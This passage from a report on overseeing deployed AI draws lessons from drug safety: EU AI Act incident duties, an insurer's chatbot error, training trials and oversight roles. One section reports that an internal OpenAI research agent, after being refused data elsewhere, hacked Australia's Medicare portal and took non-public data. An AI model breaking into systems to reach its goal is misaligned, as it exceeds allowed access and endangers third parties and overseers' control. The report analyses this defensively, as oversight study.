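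The AI Act has similar duties for high-risk AI systems, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A separate duty in the Act covers staff's general AI literacy.

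If the deployer has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first and then the authority.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

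- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines below are outer limits, and the provider can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

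| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious suspected drug reaction | Drug company | 15 days |
| Non-serious drug reaction in the EU | Drug company | 90 days |
| Serious AI incident | Provider | 15 days |
| Death possibly caused by AI | Provider | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Provider | 2 days |
| Serious AI incident that a deployer identifies | Deployer | Immediately |

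The word "indirectly" matters a great deal for systems that give advice, because a person nearly always acts between the answer and the harm. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents for consultation in September 2025.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that the rules will cover systems on the market before the 2027 date only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

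The insurer's chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system, because it explains existing cover and neither assesses members' risk nor sets their premiums. If the insurer used AI to calculate premiums, Article 26 would apply, but as a financial institution the insurer could meet the basic duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. A wrong answer about scans is not a serious incident unless it seriously harms someone's health or breaches fundamental rights obligations.

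Still, the insurer can borrow from Article 26. Keeping logs for at least six months would cover most late bills, and a rule about when to suspend the system would spare staff an argument when a problem arises.

The United States has no general federal duty for deployers to report AI incidents, but some narrower rules bind them. Hospitals have ten working days to notify the FDA and the manufacturer of a death that a medical device may have caused, and to notify the manufacturer of a serious injury. Some AI systems count as medical devices. Colorado's 2024 law imposes a duty of care on developers and deployers, but legislators have postponed it, so deployers there need to check its current text. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents but places no such duty on the businesses that use their models.

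In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that existing regulators could handle many of the problems that a reporting system uncovers, without new AI-specific powers. For the insurer, that would be the authority that already supervises its claims handling. It makes sense to find out now which official there would read a letter about a chatbot.

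### What late notice cost in Australia

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

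OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message until the following afternoon. They began validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email.

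| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which would make the first delay much shorter, but the tabled documents support a date in June.

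The direct harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor. But for 83 days Services Australia unknowingly ran a portal that would carry out outsiders' instructions without a password. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. The delay also left the government dependent on OpenAI's account of the incident, and ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September.

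A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced the 15-day limit that applies to drug companies, counted from 12 August, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The 54 days before 12 August would have stayed the same, because the limit only starts to run once somebody notices the problem. The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't have helped, since it generally excludes research and testing before release and its incident reports concern high-risk systems.

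Services Australia was a bystander rather than the agent's deployer, so it had no contract with OpenAI and no contact there who knew whom to call. The insurer could be in the same position if someone else's agent damages its website, or its own chatbot could harm a clinic. In both cases it needs an address that someone reads every few hours, including at weekends, and a telephone number for urgent cases.

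Australia plans a dedicated regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society responded by asking for capability requirements for the people who investigate serious AI incidents, and its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan. A duty to notify does little if the people who receive the notifications can't tell which ones are important.

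### The insurer's decision

Suppose the claims specialist presents her nine cases before anyone has replayed the conversations. The chatbot may be quoting last year's rule to every member whose plan changed in January, or the nine may be stray errors. Checking all the booklets will take two weeks. In that time, the chatbot will have roughly 10,000 conversations about scan approval, 3,000 of them with members on the changed plans.

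If the fault is general, the chatbot will give about 100 wrong answers in that time. We assume that 25 of the members who receive them will act on them and be billed an average of €1,400, or €35,000 in total. We also assume that if the insurer restricts the chatbot, half of the affected members will phone instead, and each ten-minute call will cost €5.

| Option for two weeks | Extra calls | Cost of calls | Main remaining harm |
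|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | €0 | Up to 25 members with unexpected bills |
| Stop scan answers for the changed plans | 1,500 | €7,500 | Some members don't phone and have to guess |
| Stop all scan answers | 5,000 | €25,000 | The same, for over three times as many members |
| Switch the chatbot off | 250,000 | €1.25 million | Long queues for everyone, including urgent callers |

If *p* is the probability that the fault is general, restricting the chatbot is worthwhile on these figures when *p* × €35,000 exceeds the cost of the calls. Stopping all scan answers requires *p* to be above 71%, while stopping them only for the changed plans requires 21%. Nine transcripts with the same mistake are easily enough evidence to meet the lower threshold. A narrower restriction therefore lets staff act earlier and on weaker evidence.

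The scan problem alone doesn't justify switching the chatbot off, because handling the calls would take about 520 full-time agents. The best argument for switching it off is the harm that staff may not have found yet, since a clean sample of 1,500 other conversations is still compatible with nearly 1,000 harms in two weeks. But there is no evidence of those harms, and a shutdown would certainly cause queues.

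The money figures leave out the most important distinction, which is whether the insurer can undo the harm. It can pay the €1,400 itself, and probably should, since its own chatbot gave the wrong advice, but it can't undo a delayed diagnosis. If the old booklet also makes the chatbot tell members that a covered scan isn't covered, some of them will go without, and a few will have a tumour that the scan would have found. Even a small chance of that should outweigh several thousand euros of phone calls. For the same reason, one credible transcript in which the chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait for approval is enough to stop such answers the same hour, before any replay.

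If the replacement message is "I can't answer questions about scans", members have to guess whether they need approval. "Please assume that you need approval, and call us before your appointment" is safer, because an unnecessary request takes only a phone call, whereas failing to ask can cost €1,400. The message should also tell members who believe a scan isn't covered to check.

Before imposing the restriction, staff should agree on what would end it. They could require 300 correct answers in a row from the corrected chatbot, which by the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%. Without such a condition, the restriction may last for months because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

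### Deciding, escalating and writing

People who weigh benefit and risk have to compare the options available to them. Customer service staff may see only the members with bills, and the product team may see only the chatbot's million conversations. With a table like the one above, both groups have to state their assumptions, and anyone who disagrees can change a number. If members who get a wrong answer act on it half the time instead of a quarter, the loss doubles and the 71% threshold falls to about 36%. Staff should spend Friday afternoon checking whichever assumption would reverse the decision if it were wrong.

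Escalating under uncertainty means passing on a suspicion before it is ready. A useful message has the evidence, the main doubt, a proposed action and a time by which the sender needs an answer:

> The chatbot has given nine members last year's approval rule. We haven't replayed the conversations, so we don't know how common this is. I propose to stop the chatbot from answering questions about scans for the changed plans at 5 p.m. today unless you object.

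The last sentence works only if management has agreed beforehand to treat silence as consent. The person on duty should have written authority to restrict a topic for, say, 72 hours without asking anyone. Managers can overrule the restriction, but only explicitly. A practice run on a quiet day will show whether the switch works and the duty phone is charged.

Letters to suppliers should begin with a precise question. In the scan case, the insurer could ask whether other customers have seen the model use an older document instead of a newer one. Complaining that the model is unreliable would start a pointless argument, because the insurer put the old booklet in the library. If the insurer needs an answer before lifting the restriction, the letter should give a date and the reason for it.

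A regulator needs to know what happened, when staff found out, how many people it may affect and what the company has done. As in a case report, staff should label any guesses about the cause. Staff who are used to polished reports may delay the first letter until it is complete, although Article 73 expressly allows an incomplete one. The subject line also matters. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for such tips. If the subject line had stated that an OpenAI agent had entered the agency's server, the email might have reached a senior official sooner.

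People affected by an error mostly want to know what to do. EMA managed this well with semaglutide when it described the warning sign and told patients to see a doctor at once. The insurer's letter could be as short:

> On 4 March our chatbot wrongly told you that your knee scan did not need our approval. We will pay the clinic's bill of €1,400, so please don't pay it yourself. If the chatbot has advised you about any other scan since January, please call us before your appointment.

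Lawyers may want to remove "That was wrong" from the letter to the member, and staff should have that argument with them before the first incident. Saying that she "may have received information that was not fully up to date" protects the company a little, but she may not realise that the letter concerns her and may pay the bill.

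## How drug safety trains its staff, and what the training achieves

Training in drug safety depends on the job. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists report suspected reactions alongside their ordinary work, and get at most a few hours of teaching on it. Specialists at companies and regulators process cases and look for signals, and some of them hold a degree in the subject. A few senior people, such as a company's qualified person, are responsible for the whole system and rely mainly on broad courses and experience. Nearly all the controlled trials of training concern the reporters.

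### What doctors, nurses and pharmacists learn

In September 2016 the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre Lareb, acting for WHO, brought together university teachers, drug safety staff and officials to agree on what every health student should know about drug safety. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* summarises their curriculum, which has five aspects: understanding why pharmacovigilance matters, and preventing, recognising, managing and reporting adverse reactions.

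Most of this training concerns the care of individual patients. To prevent drug reactions, students learn to ask about earlier ones and check which other medicines the patient takes. To recognise a reaction, they practise telling it apart from symptoms of the patient's illness. Managing it may mean lowering the dose, changing the drug or explaining to a frightened patient what happened. Reporting comes last because earlier courses had taught little else, and the group expected that students who had seen what reactions do to patients would want to report them. That is plausible, but nobody has followed students after graduation to check.

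Medical, pharmacy and nursing students typically get two to five hours on pharmacovigilance in their whole degree, so the group designed its material to fit into existing pharmacology courses. Perdigão, Afonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacovigilance teaching and learning*, examined 93 course unit descriptions from 17 health degrees in Portugal. Only three described a compulsory unit on pharmacovigilance, and 39 contained none of the related terms they searched for. They also surveyed health professionals, 54.7% of whom said they had never reported an adverse reaction. The survey went out through social media and email, so its respondents may not be typical.

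Some courses make students file a real report. *The potential of training specialist oncology nurses in real-life reporting* describes a course at a Dutch college in which nurses heard a lecture, reported an unknown or unexpected reaction from their own work, and then discussed the reports as a group. An assessor from Lareb, whose job is to read such reports, helped lead the course.

### What specialists learn

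In 2014 a group of experts from WHO's network and the International Society of Pharmacovigilance (ISoP) published a curriculum for the entire field. It has 15 chapters of about equal length, each with four sections of four to six subsections, or about 300 subsections in all. Chapter topics include individual case reports, spontaneous reporting systems, signal detection, observational studies after approval, sources of information and communication. More specific subjects range from genetic testing to counterfeit medicines.

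Chapters 4 to 15 each have three or four practical exercises. The group thought the first three chapters needed only theory. A teacher who spent one day on each chapter and one on each set of exercises would need 27 working days, though the group also allows for a one-day course that covers only the main points of each chapter. The exercises are outlines, and the teacher has to supply the cases.

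The group included as many proposals as possible and used no formal procedure to reach agreement, such as the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. The resulting list is useful for checking whether a course has left anything out, but it is a poor guide to what matters most because every chapter gets the same space.

APEC's *Pharmacovigilance Curriculum*, from the forum of Pacific Rim economies, is much shorter, with 18 topics. Two of them include case studies: assessing whether a drug caused the harm in a single report, and detecting signals. Both tasks require judgement, which people are unlikely to learn from a lecture. Other courses use exercises to teach different skills. Students at the University of Namur in Belgium write a structured report that follows EU guidelines and work in groups on ways to reduce a risk. A WHO online course on vaccine reactions,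 which appears in PAHO's *Pharmacovigilance training at WHO*, teaches officials when to open an investigation, what information they need and how to talk to the people involved.

Specialists who study medicines in large populations have their own list of competencies, which the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology revised in *Updated core competencies in pharmacoepidemiology to inform contemporary curricula and training* (2024). It has 55 competencies in five domains: epidemiology, clinical pharmacology, regulatory science, statistics and data science, and communication and other professional skills. Of these, 25 are new since 2012. The working group merged or reworded some of the old ones but dropped none. This list also comes from expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether people who have all 55 competencies do better work.

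Much of the learning happens on the job. A new case processor usually starts with simple cases, and an experienced colleague checks the coding, seriousness and narrative before the report goes out. EU companies must also audit their pharmacovigilance systems, and regulators inspect them. If an auditor finds that cases arrived late because sales staff forgot to pass them on, the company knows whom to train. Regulators also train their own staff for inspections. WHO offers them a course on planning and conducting inspections, and EMA's *Pharmacovigilance training materials* include a course on quality management.

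On-the-job training can leave large gaps. *Current career situations of Chinese pharmacovigilance professionals working for pharmaceutical companies* reports a survey of company staff in China. Most respondents had a bachelor's degree in medicine or pharmacy and under three years in the field. In-house training was widespread, yet respondents wanted to improve in every area of the work. The international courses available in China lasted only one or two days.

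Longer courses and degrees exist, but passing one doesn't prove that someone can do the job. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine runs a certificate in pharmacoepidemiology and pharmacovigilance, and according to the school's *Module Specification* for 2024–25, the whole mark depends on a timed exam with short-answer questions. Such an exam can test whether a candidate knows what a duplicate report is, but not whether she would notice one among 200 cases.

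### What accountable leaders learn

Training for leaders is broader. The pharmaceutical medicine syllabus that PharmaTrain (2024) developed with two other bodies has more than a dozen sections, one of which covers drug safety. Others cover drug discovery, clinical trials, ethics and law, regulatory affairs and health economics. This suits people who have to weigh harms against benefits and argue their case to colleagues from other departments. APEC's list includes decision-making methods and types of safety measures, such as recalls.

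Neither document describes how people learn to act on weak evidence under a deadline, which was the hardest part of the insurer's decision about scans. Leaders probably learn it mostly by watching others do it.

### The trial in northern Portugal

The best-known evidence that training changes behaviour comes from Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*. They included all national health service doctors in northern Portugal and divided the region into 15 areas, each with a hospital and its surrounding outpatient centres. They randomly assigned four areas with 1,388 doctors to training and 11 areas with 5,063 doctors to a control group. Randomising whole areas keeps trained doctors from passing on what they learned to colleagues in the control group.

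Between March and July 2004, trainers offered the doctors one-hour visits on reporting. They tailored the content to gaps that an earlier study had found, and they left a reminder card and a report form. The researchers then counted reports for 13 to 16 months.

Before the visits, the doctors in the training group filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year. The training added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, which made the rate roughly ten times that of the control group (relative risk 10.2, 95% interval 3.8 to 27.5). The interval is wide partly because only four areas received training. Even with the increase, the trained doctors filed only about one report a year for every ten doctors. The difference between the groups was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months.

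More reports are of little use if they are all trivial, so Figueiras and colleagues also counted particular kinds.

| Kind of report | Share before training | Share of the added reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 57% | 33% |
| Unexpected | 21% | 31% |
| Strong suspicion that the drug was the cause | 71% | 72% |
| About a new drug | 49% | 47% |

The shares are calculated from the rates in the trial. The added reports were less often serious, but about as likely to involve a strong suspicion and somewhat more likely to concern an unexpected reaction, the kind regulators most want to hear about. Before the visits, the training group had filed only about ten reports a year, so the comparison is rough.

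### Later trials and how fast the effect fades

In *Improving the Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Herdeiro, Polónia and colleagues found that similar visits to pharmacists raised reports to nearly six times the control group's rate, but the difference was significant for only eight months.

Workshops increased doctors' reporting of adverse drug reactions much more than short phone calls did. In *Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (2012), Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues presented a real case to doctors at a workshop and had them fill in the report form for it. Other doctors got a call with a few questions, such as whether they had ever suspected a reaction and whether they remembered how to report one. Over 20 months, the workshop group reported at four times the control group's rate. The telephone group's rate was almost the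 same as the control group's (relative risk 1.02), and its reports rose only in the first four months.

The published 95% interval for the workshop result, 3.86 to 4.08, must be much too narrow. An interval that narrow would require at least 5,000 reports from the 438 doctors in the workshop group, or more than 11 each. After training, doctors in the 2004 trial filed about one report a year for every ten doctors. Only 200 of the 1,472 doctors assigned to a workshop or a call took part, so the figures include many doctors who weren't trained.

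Training added less in a region where doctors already reported more. *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015) describes group sessions for doctors in north-west Spain. Before the sessions, the reporting rate there was 28.1 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, nearly four times the Portuguese figure. The trained doctors reported at 2.3 times the control group's rate in the first four months, but at 1.04 times that rate in the next four, so the effect had almost disappeared.

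Two reviews have pooled these studies. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) compared the odds of a report in the trained and control groups at different times after training.

| Months after training | Workshops: odds ratio (95% interval) | Telephone: odds ratio (95% interval) |
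|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 (11.6–25.1) | 4.3 (2.0–9.3) |
| 8 | 4.0 (2.5–6.6) | 1.7 (0.7–3.9) |
| 12 | 3.5 (2.2–5.7) | 2.5 (0.9–6.6) |
| 16 | 3.1 (1.3–7.5) | 0.7 (0.3–1.8) |

The workshops lost most of their effect between the fourth and the eighth month, but some of it lasted more than a year. All the workshop figures come from Portugal, where there was a lot of room for improvement. Part of the early peak may also be old cases that doctors remembered during the training and then reported, though the trials didn't test this.

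In the other review, *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) are less confident about the size of the effect. They pooled five trials of a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form, and estimated that reports triple (relative risk 3.0, interval 1.5 to 5.9), but rated the certainty of this evidence as low. They also write that the effect lasted no longer than six months in almost all the studies. That understates the effect of the Portuguese visits and workshops, where the difference stayed significant for between eight months and more than a year. Their suggestion that organisers might have to repeat the sessions every six months still makes sense, because the effect weakens early. For a call centre with 300 agents, a one-hour session twice a year would take 600 hours of staff time, or nearly four months of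 one person's work.

Four of the five trials also used the same 15 Portuguese areas, and the four areas that had received visits in 2004 later received the workshops and phone calls. The later trials therefore partly tested a refresher course against a control group that had never received the visits. The only independent replication is the Spanish trial, which found the smallest effect among the face-to-face trials.

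Written reminders alone did little to increase reporting. In *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011) randomised 151 Swedish primary care units and sent half of them a one-page letter three times in a year, but the number of reports did not rise significantly. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes an Israeli programme of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. Reports reached 74 times the control level during the programme, then gradually declined. One medical centre had the programme and two did not, so other differences between the centres could have contributed to the increase.

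Changing a form may cost less than training staff. In one French study in the Cochrane review by Shalviri and colleagues, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports (relative risk 2.1, interval 1.1 to 3.8). A form also stays in place after staff have forgotten their training. The evidence on paying doctors to report is too weak to use. Reports rose at hospitals in Spain and China that did so, but the increases could have had other causes, and the Chinese hospitals also fined doctors for missed cases. Payment could also tempt people to report reactions that never happened.

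### What the trials did not measure

None of the 15 studies in the Cochrane review counted false reports. A course that tripled reporting would do very well on the measure these trials used, even if half of the additional reports were worthless and left the people who process them worse off. The shares in the Portuguese trial make this unlikely there but don't rule it out, because a well-written report with a strong suspicion may still be wrong.

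More reports are meant to help find harmful drugs sooner, but the studies that Shalviri and colleagues collected measured only the number and kind of reports people filed. A regulator probably learns more from three reports of an unknown reaction than from 90 of a known one, so the effect on signal detection could be much larger or much smaller than a threefold increase in reports suggests.

There is even less evidence about specialists. Assessors agree more often after discussing their criteria, but none of the curricula comes with evidence that trained assessors find signals sooner, code more accurately or close false alarms faster than people who learned on the job.

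Researchers could run a simple test of whether training helps assessors notice problems sooner. They would give trained and untrained assessors the same old reports in order of arrival and record when each assessor first raised a concern. Some reports would be about products that later received a warning. These products would have to be obscure, because experienced assessors would remember well-known cases. EMA's staff tested their algorithm on historical problems in much the same way.

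A knowledge test after training may be a poor guide to whether staff will file reports. When Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues pooled three trials that tested knowledge, the improvement was not statistically significant. None of the three was among the five trials they used to estimate the effect on reporting.

### Which parts depend on medicines

Of the five domains of pharmacoepidemiology, only clinical pharmacology is mostly about medicines. Regulatory science covers drug law, but also the general skill of finding out who must be told and by when. Epidemiology, statistics and communication would need little more than new examples to suit AI monitoring. Perhaps five of APEC's 18 topics depend on medicines: the international drug guidelines, the medical coding dictionaries, medication errors, pharmacovigilance inspections, and measures such as withdrawing a licence. A claims specialist could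 learn the rest, which include data mining, causality assessment and risk communication, from chatbot cases.

Drug safety training is harder to adapt for AI monitoring than its topic titles suggest, because the methods rely on medical knowledge that students already have. In causality assessment, for example, whether a harm followed at a plausible time is a question that applies to both drugs and AI. To answer it for a drug, the assessor has to know how long the drug stays in the body. For a chatbot, she would need to know when a new booklet went live, which documents the search tool can reach and how much the model's answers vary between runs. The WHO student curriculum depends even more on medical knowledge, since preventing, recognising and managing reactions is largely pharmacology.

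The same problem limits what a deployer can learn from the reporting trials. The doctors and pharmacists could already recognise a suspicious rash or a failing liver, and an hour's training on why and how to report got them to pass on what they saw. A call centre agent can likewise learn to record a comment such as "your robot told me I didn't need permission". But if a member repeats a wrong rule without complaining, the agent will notice only if she knows the right one. No trial has tested whether an hour of training can teach people to recognise harm in a subject they don't know.

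## Roles and skills in an organisation that deploys AI

A deployer needs people who know its business as well as people who understand AI. In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops on monitoring deployed AI, with over 250 participants. Practitioners there reported difficulty hiring qualified AI experts and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence".

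The workshops show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what participants said and didn't survey organisations. At the largest workshop, only about 42 of the 157 participants described themselves as deployers or distributors of AI, and about 84 as academic researchers. Participants could choose more than one role.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table adds someone at the insurer who could judge each one.

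| Category | Question | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Claims specialist who knows the approval rules |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Website engineer |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and do people understand the system? | Call centre and complaints staff |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Security team |
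| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Compliance officer |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Nobody in particular; perhaps an analyst with claims data |

No single employee is likely to cover all six. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Drug safety also has the most to offer here, because its case reports record what a person understood and did.

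Participants also asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. Another worry was staff who use AI on personal accounts. If a call centre agent pastes a member's question into her own chatbot, the insurer has no log of the answer she reads out. Someone therefore has to keep a list of the AI tools staff actually use, which is only possible if staff can admit to using one without getting into trouble.

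### How many deployers check their systems

The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for example to estimate which inpatients might deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after installation, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025).

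These figures include hospitals that checked only some of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* counts only hospitals that checked all or most of them. By that definition, the share that checked accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. The share that monitored models after installation was 58.1%. If the stricter definition explains the gap between 79% and 58.1%, about one hospital in five monitored some of its models but not most of them.

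Money and expertise seem to affect whether hospitals evaluate AI locally. A study of more than 2,400 hospitals, reported by Healthcare Dive, linked local evaluation to financial resources and to the technical ability to build models in-house. This fits the complaints at the NIST workshops, though richer hospitals may differ from poorer ones in many other ways that could explain the link.

The hospitals described their own practice, so a "yes" could mean a weekly review or a single look at the vendor's report. Predictive models are also easier to check than a chatbot. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, the hospital knows a few days later whether it was right. The insurer learns that a chatbot's answer was wrong only when someone reads it or complains.

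Health insurers report even more governance. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, found that nearly 92% of the health insurers it surveyed had AI governance principles modelled on its own. Insurers also reported testing for drift and bias. But according to NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the survey deliberately counted generalised linear models, a traditional statistical method that insurers have long used, so some of the testing may concern pricing formulas. Having principles also doesn't show that insurers' staff have the time or skill to apply them.

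### Who oversees what

Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed its AI monitoring system with the people who would use it. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and technical experts. After building a working version, the team interviewed eight more people, and specialists then checked the interface for design faults.

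Users needed performance dashboards, summaries they could expand for detail, and a separate page for each model. The hardest part was helping teams across the health system follow and respond to the same problem. The study covers design and doesn't show that the hospital now catches failing models sooner. Still, the insurer could copy the method with little effort by asking a call centre agent, a claims specialist and an engineer what each would need to see at the start of the week.

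*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of human oversight. Real-time overseers can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. Systemic overseers look at many outputs over days or weeks and change the system or the way people use it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. One person can fill several of these roles.

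The insurer can't have a person approve a million conversations a month. Its real-time layer consists of filters and human agents who take over when a member asks for one. Most of its monitoring staff therefore work in the systemic layer, which they share with the supplier.

Gaube and colleagues also say that overseers must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and a practical way to do so in the circumstances. An agent who hears complaints but can't open transcripts lacks information. A manager who can read every transcript but can't restrict a topic has, in effect, responsibility without control. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure, because the organisation believes that a human is in charge.

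They tried their template for planning oversight on paper in four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers could each leave a problem for the other to handle. These exercises test whether the template helps people think, but not whether the resulting oversight works. GOV.UK Chat, which uses log reviews and live monitoring, is a real example of oversight outside health care.

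The risk from the hiring case may be common, since ASTP found that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI at three-quarters of hospitals. Sharing the work is often sensible, and Gaube and colleagues think it may be necessary. But one named person should be responsible for each decision, such as switching off answers about scans.

### Drug safety departments as deployers

Drug safety departments now face the problems of a deployer themselves, because they use AI to extract data from reports, find duplicates, translate, and help assess whether a drug caused a reaction. The most detailed guidance on supervising these tools is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It records what experts brought together by CIOMS from regulators, companies and universities agreed on.

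CIOMS bases the amount of supervision on how much harm an error could do and on whether the AI works alone. A tool that misses some duplicates in a huge database does little damage, but one that delays a serious signal about a widely used drug could harm many people. A company might have a person approve every output at first, then check only a sample once the tool has proved reliable. If a tool that sorts cases by seriousness starts to miss serious ones, staff should review every case it labelled non-serious until they understand the fault.

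To supervise such tools, drug safety staff need to understand what the AI can do, where it tends to fail and how to judge its output. CIOMS considers the ability to carry out or assess a performance evaluation crucial, even for people who buy AI rather than build it. Training should explain how the software works internally and which kinds of cases it handles badly. CIOMS also suggests that drug safety staff, data scientists and quality staff train together. It wants organisations to evaluate these courses, which is sensible because its recommendations, like the drug safety curricula, rest on expert agreement.

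CIOMS expects AI to take over repetitive work and leave people the harder cases, but also to shrink the drug safety workforce and leave it less experienced. Software will probably take over the simple cases first, and those are the ones newcomers usually learn on. A department could set aside one case in ten for manual processing. New staff would get practice, the department could compare the software's work with a person's, and somebody would still know how to do the job if the software failed.

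The insurer will have the same tools, perhaps a language model that summarises complaints and suggests codes. If the model comes from the chatbot's supplier and uses the same document library, it could treat last year's approval rule as correct and classify the complaint as the member's misunderstanding. Staff should test a monitoring tool on cases where they already know the chatbot was wrong.

### Over-reliance on automated output

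People who check automated output tend to accept it, which is known as automation bias. CIOMS warns that this risk grows when a tool has performed well in tests, and that language models increase it further because their errors can look convincing. People also miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones, so a tool that makes fewer errors can be harder to supervise.

Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at long periods of passive watching, and that explanations from the AI don't guarantee that overseers understand it. Overseers can also introduce errors by overriding correct answers. Employers can make things worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, as a bonus for closing cases fast would at the insurer.

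The insurer can't detect over-reliance by counting how often staff accept the software's suggestions. Suppose the software suggests a code for each of the 167 chatbot complaints received in an average month, and 2% of its suggestions are wrong. A case handler who checks carefully will accept about 164, and one who accepts everything without reading will accept 167, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart.

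Planted errors are a better test, and CIOMS recommends them for training. Suppose a supervisor replaces 20 suggestions with wrong ones and the handler corrects 14. Her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%, so one test gives only a rough estimate.

The test should also establish whether the suggestions misled her or the cases were hard. The supervisor can give the same 20 cases to similar handlers without suggestions. If they code 18 correctly on average, the wrong suggestions probably caused most of her errors. If they also average only 14, the codes need better definitions.

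CIOMS also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing an unexpected output that is correct. The planted set should therefore include some surprising but correct suggestions, or staff will learn to pass the test by rejecting anything odd.

### What the EU's AI literacy duty requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to every provider and deployer, so it covers the insurer's chatbot even if the chatbot isn't high-risk. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate or use AI on their behalf. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 softened this requirement.

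Under the new wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the AI, and the people it affects. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a learning platform, welcomes the change as pragmatic because the duty remains.

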